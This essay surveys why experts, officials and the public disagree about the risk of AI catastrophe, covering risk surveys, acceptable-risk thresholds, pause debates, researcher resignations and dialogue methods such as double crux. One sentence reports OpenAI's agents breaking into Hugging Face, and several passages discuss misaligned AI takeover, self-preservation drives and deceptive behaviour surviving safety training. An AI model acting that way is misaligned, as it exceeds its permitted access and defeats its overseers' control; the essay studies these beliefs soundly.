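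When asked whether the field should spend more or less on various risks, these respondents leaned slightly towards less for takeover by misaligned AI (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). They wanted considerably more spending on the danger that a small group of people would use AI to seize power (an average of +0.78).

Attendees may have cared more about tyranny than about extinction, but the answers could also reflect the question, which asked about changes to existing spending when the field already spends heavily on misaligned AI. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. The clearest pattern linked preferences to forecasts, though of timing rather than of catastrophe. People who expected AI that could automate nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, and people who expected it later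 leaned towards spending less.

The survey didn't ask about a pause. One respondent wanted to add a slowdown as a separate category and give it much more money because every alternative looked fragile to them.

Some comments suggest that respondents' values affected their estimates. One person put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but doubted that a future in which people had lost power would necessarily be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences continued to shape the future after humans were gone. Two people could agree completely about what will happen and still report different probabilities because they disagree about which futures count as disempowerment.

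### Officials who gave both an estimate and a limit

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security professionals how much risk of catastrophe from AI is acceptable. Rudner had wondered the same about the atomic bomb. The institute's project was inspired by Arthur Compton, who had to answer that question about the bomb in 1942.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 of the 350 people invited. Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. The sample wasn't random because the institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which probably attracted people who already thought AI was important. The institute had support from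 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Forecasting Research Institute helped refine the questions, and two of its staff are among the report's authors.

About 26% of respondents estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, reports that 40% put the chance at 5% or more. Most respondents thought extinction, a far larger disaster, was less than 1% likely within 50 years.

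They then said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. This comes close to asking people directly for their decision thresholds.

| Highest acceptable probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | About 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

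If all of these people put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, the risk would be over the limit for the 35% in the first row and under it for the 26% who would accept 5% or more. These two groups would still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, even if sharing evidence had brought everyone to the same forecast. Of all the surveys, this one provides the best evidence that thresholds differ enough to matter.

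The institute drew more attention to a comparison of each person's risk estimate with the highest risk they would accept. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. For 45% of them, the estimate fell in a higher range than the limit, for 16% it fell in the same range, and for 39% it fell in a lower one. The institute combined the first two groups and announced that 61% saw the risk as at or above the level they would accept.

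The data support a weaker claim than that headline. People chose ranges rather than exact numbers, so someone whose two answers fell in the same range could have been slightly over or slightly under their limit. The 61% is also only 34 of the 56 people who gave both answers. That is less than a third of the 111 who took part, though the foreword calls them "a majority of respondents". A safer reading is that, among those 56, slightly more people were over their own limit (25) than under it (22).

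The limits reflect factual beliefs as well as values. Someone who thinks that losing the lead in AI to China would be disastrous should accept more risk to keep it, and how disastrous it would be is partly a question of fact. People may also adjust one answer to suit the other. An official who strongly favours rapid development might, for that reason, report both a low risk estimate and a high limit.

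### Did the officials' policies follow their numbers?

If officials acted on their own risk limits, those whose risk estimates exceeded their limits should have preferred caution. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards or strongly favoured safety, 29% favoured speed, and 38% chose "balanced". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but in a sample of 111 the margin is about three people.

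Some people who thought the risk was already too high therefore probably didn't favour safety over speed. If the 56 respondents who gave both numbers were typical, 45% of all respondents estimated a risk above their own limit, and at least 13% did so without leaning towards safety. But someone who chose "balanced" might think present policy is reckless and want it to be much more cautious. Others may doubt that slowing down would help.

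On other questions, people with very different forecasts wanted the same thing. The middle half of respondents' estimates of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 33%. Yet 96% agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The rule in the first row of the earlier table can explain this agreement. The disadvantages of keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch are very small compared with the harm of an accidental war, so even a small chance of an AI error justifies it. Agreement fell to 56% for a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, where a military might give up a larger advantage.

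The US Defense Department weighs the risks the opposite way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its January 2026 strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence gives no probability for either risk, so a reader can't tell whether its writers thought misaligned AI was unlikely or thought falling behind would be worse.

The published results also don't include a comparison of each person's risk estimate with their position on speed and safety. The institute has invited outside researchers to analyse the data, and this comparison would be an obvious place to start. For example, they could test whether, among people who put the risk at 1–5%, the limit each person sets predicts whether they favour speed or safety. If so, that would directly support the threshold form. Otherwise, something else divides these people, such as their beliefs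 about what would work.

The answers could already be out of date. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili stressed the survey closed on July 15, just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Asking the same people again would show whether the incident changed their estimates, their limits or both. The evidence explanation predicts that the estimates would move but gives no reason for the limits to change unless people had also learned something about the benefits of AI.

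### Would a slowdown work?

People who share the same forecast and values can still disagree about a pause if they disagree about what it would achieve. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a US Treasury official rejects a pause on these grounds: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The official could believe this while thinking the risk is high and caring about it as much as people who support a pause.

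The less of the risk a pause would remove, the higher the chance of catastrophe must be to justify it, so support for a pause should depend heavily on who joins. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a pause would do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe. If one company pauses alone and removes only a twentieth of the risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 20% to justify the pause, so this person should oppose it. If all the leading companies and countries pause together and remove half the risk, with the same relative harm, the threshold is 2%, so this person should support it. If a lone pause would give the lead to a less careful rival, it would increase the risk, and no estimate of the chance of catastrophe could justify it on these grounds.

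Employees of AI companies seem to reason along these lines. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They didn't promise to slow down themselves. Their position is coherent if they think the danger is high, and it would be odd to sign such a statement if they thought it was low, though a critic could suspect that people with well-paid jobs find the argument convenient.

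People also disagree about whether such an agreement is possible. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. The national security professionals had similar doubts. Around three-quarters of them rated testing and evaluating models as effective against catastrophic risk, but only 44% gave international coordination a high rating, the lowest of any approach. They favoured arms control for AI weapons by 61% to 10%. Most of those who wrote their own answer gave conditional support, and some questioned whether anyone could design or enforce such an agreement.

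A better survey would remove this uncertainty by telling respondents what effect a policy would have. It could describe a two-year pause that every major country joins and that halves the risk, state what people would give up for it, and ask whether respondents support it. If respondents with the same risk estimate still disagreed, doubts about China or enforcement could not be the reason, provided they accepted the description. Varying the stated sacrifice would show how much each respondent would give up to halve the risk.

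### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers who shared a fear about AI acted on it differently. Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning, reported by Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, stayed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon's concern and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade.

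Other people with high estimates also work for the companies they worry about. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

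Staying doesn't show that researchers disbelieve their own risk estimates or mind extinction less than Coxon does. When deciding whether to resign, a researcher should weigh how much leaving would change the risk, rather than the total risk. Suppose a safety researcher puts extinction at 10% and expects it to be 10.001% if they leave, because someone less careful would take over the work. They have a reason to stay, and would have the same reason if the two figures were 70% and 70.001%. A colleague who believes their presence makes the company look safer than it is, and so speeds up the race, has a reason to leave at either level of risk.

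This makes resignations a poor test of values, and the people involved are also few and all chose to speak in public. Coxon and Hubinger may disagree only about whether a safety researcher does more good inside Anthropic or outside it. They may also differ in a way that the cost ratio doesn't include. Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever would happen if they refused, and they would resign even if they expected their departure to make the danger slightly worse.

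## What predicts a person's estimate of AI risk: values, personality or knowledge?

Resignations are a poor test of values, but researchers can also measure values with a questionnaire and check whether the answers predict people's estimates of AI risk, as they should if values shape those estimates. Researchers also need to measure knowledge, because it may correlate with values. For example, people who care a lot about future generations may have read more about AI safety, and their estimates might be high only because of what they read.

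The usual solution is to fit an equation such as

estimate = a + b × knowledge + c × values

to many people's answers. The number c shows how far apart the estimates of two equally knowledgeable people are if their values differ by one unit. The motivated form of the values explanation predicts that c is well away from zero. The evidence explanation and the threshold form both predict that it is close to zero.

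Even if c were zero, values could still affect estimates by influencing what people read. In a hypothetical survey, people who have read about AI safety give an average estimate of 12% and people who haven't give 2%, whatever their values. Three-quarters of those who care most about future generations have read about it, compared with a quarter of everyone else, so the two groups' averages are 9.5% and 4.5%. The equation would count the whole gap as an effect of knowledge, but if people read about AI safety *because* they cared about the future, their values caused the gap. Holding knowledge constant therefore hides the effect of selective search, which Gowers admitted to.

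Among personality traits, risk aversion would be particularly useful to measure, because it can justify acting on a smaller probability but not estimating a higher one. If risk-averse people gave higher estimates than others with the same information, something besides the evidence would probably be affecting their answers.

### Cultural cognition and climate change

Researchers have used this method for decades on other risks. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed what became the cultural theory of risk. As *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises it, people's worries about different hazards rise and fall together because they reflect an underlying cultural worldview. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed this into a theory of cultural cognition, in which people tend to fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the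 groups they belong to. His questionnaires measure how far people favour hierarchy over equality, and individual freedom over the needs of the community.

The best-known result comes from *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), by Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. They asked 1,540 US adults how serious a risk climate change was, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. The people who scored highest disagreed most, which is evidence against the idea that people disagree because some of them know too little. Those who scored higher were slightly more worried if they had egalitarian and communal values, and less worried if they had hierarchical and individualist values. Kahan's explanation was that skilled reasoners are better at finding support for their own group's view.

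The main criticism of blaming polarisation on motivated reasoning is that honest reasoning could also produce it. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who want only to be accurate will still draw different conclusions if they trust different sources, and that most studies of climate opinion can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning. People could polarise over AI risk in the same way without any bias, so a study of AI risk would have to measure whom people trust as well as what they value.

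Political identity seems to matter less for AI than for climate change, at least among the US public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. Almost identical shares of the two groups, 59% and 60%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. These questions are about policy and trust, not the probability of catastrophe, and AI could have become more partisan since.

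### Values among people who work on AI safety

Specialists' estimates matter most to the dispute, but there is much less data on their values. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists. The survey covered personality as well as opinions about the field, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

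Respondents also answered questions based on moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and liberty. Cameron Berg of AE Studio describes training a classifier to use alignment researchers' other answers to predict whether they would support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Among the measures of personality and values, the liberty score was the most useful predictor.

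This is some evidence that values affect specialists' views of policy. It makes sense, because a pause would require someone to stop companies from doing what they want, and people differ in how much they object to that. But Berg gives no effect size, and the most useful of many weak predictors can still be weak. Most of the alignment researchers supported a slowdown, so a program that always guessed "yes" would also have been right most of the time. The result fits the threshold form at least as well as the motivated form. In the threshold form, how much people value liberty affects how high a risk must be to justify a pause.

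No well-known study seems to have measured both AI experts' values and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and reported how closely the two are related. The central prediction of the motivated form is therefore still untested on the experts whose estimates it is meant to explain.

There is no result on personality either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger suggested that some forecasters simply see the world as more fragile, but this is a guess. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory predicts the same correlation for a different reason. The Forecasting Research Institute could test both explanations by giving forecasters personality and worldview questionnaires along with the questions about risk.

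### Tools and agents

Knowledge is the main alternative to values as a predictor, and there is more evidence about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overblown, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the second expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

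These are clusters of beliefs rather than two camps of people. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average agreement that future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, and the answers were too close together for most people to be at the two ends. At least 20% must have combined the two views, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Like some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, they seem to have thought the risks were smaller than others claim but still worth attention.

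Respondents knew far less about AI safety than about machine learning. Everyone had some knowledge of machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another 21% knew the idea at least fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

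The data are too weak for that conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in opinion that familiarity accounts for, about 5%. Values, personality, other knowledge and chance account for the other 95%.

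Even that 5% could come from one small group, the safety researchers, who were about 9% of the respondents. Most of them came from the fellowship programme through which Field did the survey. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. If they also scored 1.7 standard deviations above everyone else on familiarity, which is plausible for people who work on the subject, they alone would create a correlation of about −0.2. The survey might then show little more than that people who choose to work on AI safety are worried about AI and know the field's vocabulary.

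Field also found that preferences were correlated with factual beliefs. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the claim that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would sound reasoning, since people who believe AIs can always be turned off have less reason to delay.

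The question closest to values was whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Overall, 57% of respondents agreed, and answers to this question had little relation to respondents' other beliefs. This is weak evidence against the idea that moral outlook drives beliefs about risk. However, the question is partly about whether AIs can have experiences, and safety researchers agreed more than other respondents.

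### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

Familiarity could increase concern, concern could lead people to learn more, or something else could cause both. For instance, someone whose friends all work on AI safety may pick up both their vocabulary and their concern. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment can.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was an extract by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the difficulty of alignment. Another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was a warning about other technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth, used as a comparison, was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the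 nine statements again. They were slightly more concerned than before, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages differed little in their effects.

This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing the argument once is enough to persuade skeptics. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would usually miss any difference much below one point on the five-point scale, although comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. Reading one passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

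The Harvard event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares report that the mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though the audience was already worried. The 25 people from universities didn't differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure, but with so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Reading about AI risk and worrying about it probably reinforce each other. A slightly worried person might read an article, become more worried and then read a book, while an unworried person might never start reading. After a few years, a small initial difference in temperament or values could look like a large difference in knowledge. To test this, researchers would have to measure the values and estimates of newcomers to the field before they have read much, and again each year.

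### Gender, employer and expertise

Pew's survey of AI experts is the largest source on how views differ between kinds of expert. Between August and October 2024, Pew received responses from 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, about 12% of those on its list. The table gives percentages from McClain and colleagues.

| Share of experts who | Men | Women | At universities | At companies |
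|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63 | 36 | 55 | 63 |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53 | 30 | 45 | 54 |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81 | 64 | 75 | 80 |

Gender predicts an expert's optimism much better than employer does. Age predicts almost none of it, since between 54% and 57% of experts in every age group expected a positive effect. The gap between men and women is wider in percentage points among experts than in the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. But in both populations, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive.

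Women in Pew's survey were much more worried than men about bias and the misuse of data, but about equally worried about impersonation and job losses, so a general difference in anxiety doesn't fully explain the gender gap. Of the women, 27% thought that people who design AI take women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Women may have noticed failures that men overlooked, which would be a difference in evidence. They may also care more about those failures, or work in different parts of the field, since Pew's list included conferences on ethics and fairness as well as technical ones.

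Experts at universities and companies differed most on trust. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at companies. Company staff may trust companies because companies pay them, but they also see safety work that outsiders don't, and distrust of companies may keep some researchers at universities. All of these figures concern AI's general effects, and a person can expect AI to be good for the country and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

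Comparing experts with the public complicates Field's account of knowledge. Pew found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts, so the group that knew less about AI was more worried. Most of the experts were men, but that explains little of the difference. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected AI to have a positive effect, instead of 56%, which is still far above the public's 17%.

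In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 scenarios, from healthcare and art to warfare. The two groups' views of AI's risks and benefits also diverged in this study, but most of the scenarios have little to do with human extinction. The journal *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

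*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which US voters and AI experts gave separate ratings for how likely 18 harms were and how bad they would be. These ratings correspond roughly to p and L in the threshold rule. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than other harms but more damaging. Voters rated existential risks as more likely than experts did. They also tended to link the likelihood of misuse to that of political and economic harm, and those in turn to catastrophe, while experts treated these risks as more independent. A general outlook may therefore influence the public's estimates more than experts'.

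"Knowledge" means at least two things here. People who know how to build AI are less worried than the public, while those who know the AI safety literature are more worried than other experts. A study that measured only one kind of knowledge could therefore find that knowledge raises concern or lowers it, depending on the kind.

### How opponents could design a better test

Political psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether conservatives are more rigid in their thinking than liberals. One camp says they are, another says both sides are equally rigid, and a third says people at both extremes are more rigid than those in the centre. Members of all three camps designed a test together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025).

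Choosing a measure was the hardest part. The opponents listed 44 ways in which earlier researchers had measured rigidity, then rejected any that even one of them considered flawed. Some questionnaires on dogmatism, for example, contain political content, so a conservative scores as more dogmatic just for holding conservative opinions. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

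The researchers then wrote pairs of political claims, each with some evidence behind it. One claim might be that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other that state economies do better under Republican governors. A trial with 2,012 people helped them choose balanced pairs and find sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. In the main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of claims from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence and rated them again. Someone who had not published in support of any of the camps analysed the data.

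Most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less on average, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme moved one to one and a half points less. People varied in how readily they updated, but their politics explained very little of that variation. Earlier studies had often found much larger effects, and Bowes and colleagues suspect that some of those effects came from measures that were mixed up with ideology.

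An AI version could borrow most of this design. Optimists and pessimists would first agree on a measure of values, removing any item that contains a view of AI. Agreement that "technology companies have too much power", for instance, would predict worry about AI almost by definition. The two groups would then write matched pairs of findings, one reassuring and one alarming. For example, one finding might be that safety training removes most deceptive behaviour from a model, and the other that it leaves most of it in place. Participants would estimate the risk of catastrophe before and after reading one finding from each pair. If people who dislike regulation changed their estimates as much after alarming findings as after reassuring ones of equal strength, that would be good evidence against motivated reasoning.

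The political study set no threshold in advance for how large an effect would matter. Its designers later agreed on the numbers but accepted that supporters of two rival theories could each claim them. For AI, we can judge an effect by how much of the disagreement it would explain. The concerned group gave odds of catastrophe about 208 times those the skeptics gave. Suppose that a difference of one standard deviation in values doubled the odds a person gave, which would be an enormous effect by the standards of the political study. Even if the two groups' values were three standard deviations apart, that would account for a factor of only 8.

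## Ideological Turing tests and double crux: do the two sides understand each other?

Optimists and pessimists might also disagree about AI risk because each side is rejecting a distorted version of the other's case. If so, explaining each case clearly could bring them closer without new facts or a change in values. Two methods can check for this. An ideological Turing test measures whether a person can state an opponent's view so well that readers think they hold it. In a double crux conversation, two people look for one question whose answer would change both their minds.

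### Passing for a believer

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011). He was replying to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. In Alan Turing's test, a judge chats with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Caplan suggested joining a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

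With five real believers and one impostor, about a sixth of readers will pick the impostor if they all guess at random. An impostor whom half the readers identify has therefore done badly, even though the other half guessed wrong. Some genuine liberals would also get votes, which shows how suspicious the judges are.

In the first ideological Turing tests, people posted essays in their opponents' voice under their own names, and a commenter on Econlib objected that this would bias the judging. When Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal, more readers thought the attempt had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), Somin blamed this partly on readers knowing that the writer was a libertarian and partly on the essay's lack of aggressive rhetoric. So a person who understands the other side's argument can still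 fail the test by getting the tone wrong.

If AI skeptics kept failing a blind test, misunderstanding would be a serious explanation of their views. If they passed and still put the risk at 0.12%, the gap would need another explanation, such as different priors, epistemic standards or values. Caplan went further, concluding that a view is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it properly still reject it. That doesn't help much here, because it would count against both views if both sides passed.

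### Looking for the question underneath

Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose two people disagree about a claim A. A second claim B is a double crux if they disagree about B too, the person who accepts A would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B were true. CFAR's procedure has five steps:

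1. Find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it specific by defining the terms and choosing a test case, preferably a choice between actions.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists what would change their mind, and the two compare lists.
4. Imagine that B has turned out true, then false, and notice any remaining hesitation about A.
5. Repeat with B, until they reach something they can research or test.

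Suppose Ben wants a pause in AI development and Nora doesn't. They first define a pause as a two-year treaty in which the United States and China stop training models larger than today's. Ben would drop the idea if alignment research needed larger models, or if either country could cheat in secret. Nora thinks alignment research doesn't need larger models, so Ben's first condition can't explain their dispute. But she opposes the treaty because she expects cheating, and would support it if inspectors could detect a secret training run. Ben thinks they could. Both now accept that the treaty is worth signing if inspectors can catch cheats and not otherwise. A trial could settle the question, with one team hiding a training run in a data centre and another trying to find it.

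In a different conversation, Ben and Nora agree that the treaty would cut the chance of human extinction from 5% to 4.5%, but would also delay new medicines, which would cause 60 million deaths. Reducing the risk by half a percentage point would save, on average, 40 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so Nora opposes the treaty. Ben supports it because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. Nora would change her mind if she thought those possible people mattered as much as living ones, and Ben would change his if he thought they didn't matter. They have found a double crux, but no experiment can settle it. Their credences are the same, so their disagreement is value-driven, in the threshold form.

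Finding a factual crux suggests that the two sides differ in evidence, but this support is weaker than it looks because the method steers people towards facts. CFAR advises participants to discuss what they could observe in the world rather than what is good or bad. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien argues that two moral and intelligent people who disagree must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. People who follow CFAR's advice will tend to end up with a factual question even if their values also differ.

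### How well the 2023 groups understood each other

During the 2023 adversarial collaboration, skeptical and concerned participants had to summarise each other's views in their video calls. In a survey at the end, everyone was asked for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

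Each group reproduced most of the other's main points. The concerned group reproduced four of the skeptics' six: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and people can probably control dangerous AI. The skeptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six, including the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and companies' incentives to be careless.

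What each side left out is more revealing. The concerned group's version has no separate entry for the skeptics' view that 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous, although the groups disagreed enormously about timing. The skeptics left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which Teshi considered central to the dispute. (Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant giving this argument in the survey, so it may not have been typical.)

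The skeptics also named a precautionary argument as one of the best reasons for concern much more often than the concerned group did. It holds that extreme dangers call for great caution even when they are unlikely. That argument is about how much risk justifies action, whereas the concerned group mainly argued that catastrophe was fairly *likely*. Some skeptics may therefore have mistaken a disagreement about probability for one about caution.

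Some skeptics could imitate the other side's irritation as well as its arguments. Blake, a skeptic writing as a member of the concerned group, began one answer with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" and complained that the skeptics had no convincing reply to instrumental convergence.

The comparison still falls well short of an ideological Turing test. The judges were the researchers who ran the study, and they knew which side had written each answer. They also compared pooled lists, so 11 people who each understood part of the opposing case could together produce a complete summary. The writers had just spent eight weeks reading their opponents' arguments and could have repeated a point without seeing why anyone found it convincing, and nobody asked them follow-up questions.

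Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to achieve. They didn't ask participants whether the other side understood them, but some participants complained in comments that it didn't. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group overall.

A blind version would be easy to run. The organisers could remove the names from the answers, mix real answers with imitations, and ask worried researchers from outside the study which ones came from people who share their view. If these judges accepted 80% of the real answers and 75% of the skeptics' imitations, the skeptics would have nearly passed. If the judges accepted only 40% of the imitations, the skeptics would have understood less than the pooled lists suggest.

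Nobody seems to have published a blind ideological Turing test on AI risk. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, rehearsed informally for one before debating the economist Robin Hanson. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his own estimate of doom at about 50% and Hanson's at under 1%. He had read nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and practised arguing Hanson's side, but still couldn't fully predict Hanson's answers, according to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*.

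Hanson and Shapira did find a crux in how they measure AI progress. Hanson measures it by how many jobs machines have taken over, and thinks AI as capable as people could be a century away. Shapira looks at how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them, and sees progress accelerating. Both trends are matters of fact, but choosing which one to extrapolate is much like choosing a reference class, so more data on either might not settle the argument.

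### Yudkowsky and three colleagues in 2021

In late 2021, Yudkowsky discussed AI risk online with several researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the conversations almost unedited. The discussions began with Richard Ngo, and Nate Soares moderated. All the participants took the danger seriously, so the transcripts show why some worried people are much more pessimistic than others.

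Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for a newsletter and asked both to check the draft. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes their corrections. The exchange resembles an ideological Turing test, but the judges were the people whose views Shah was summarising, and they are harder to fool than readers who agree with them.

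Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought it "plausible" but unlikely that a safe, limited AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible at all, because any AI capable of such powerful work would already be dangerous. Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles to hope for. Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's phrase "main argument", because he had only been answering Ngo's questions. The published issue, Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), refers instead to his argument "in this dialogue".

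Ngo also rejected Shah's suggestion in the draft that limited AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy the world.

Shah was an expert, had the transcripts, and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's case, yet he still made mistakes that both men noticed. Mistakes this large could easily go unnoticed in the 2023 survey's one-line answers.

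Shah thought a major crux was whether AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes able to destroy the world, and wished the debate had spent longer on it. If it can, people may be able to use it to make later systems safe. Shah expected AI's reasoning to deepen gradually, which would allow for such a stage, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. This is a disagreement about how AI will develop, so it supports the evidence explanation.

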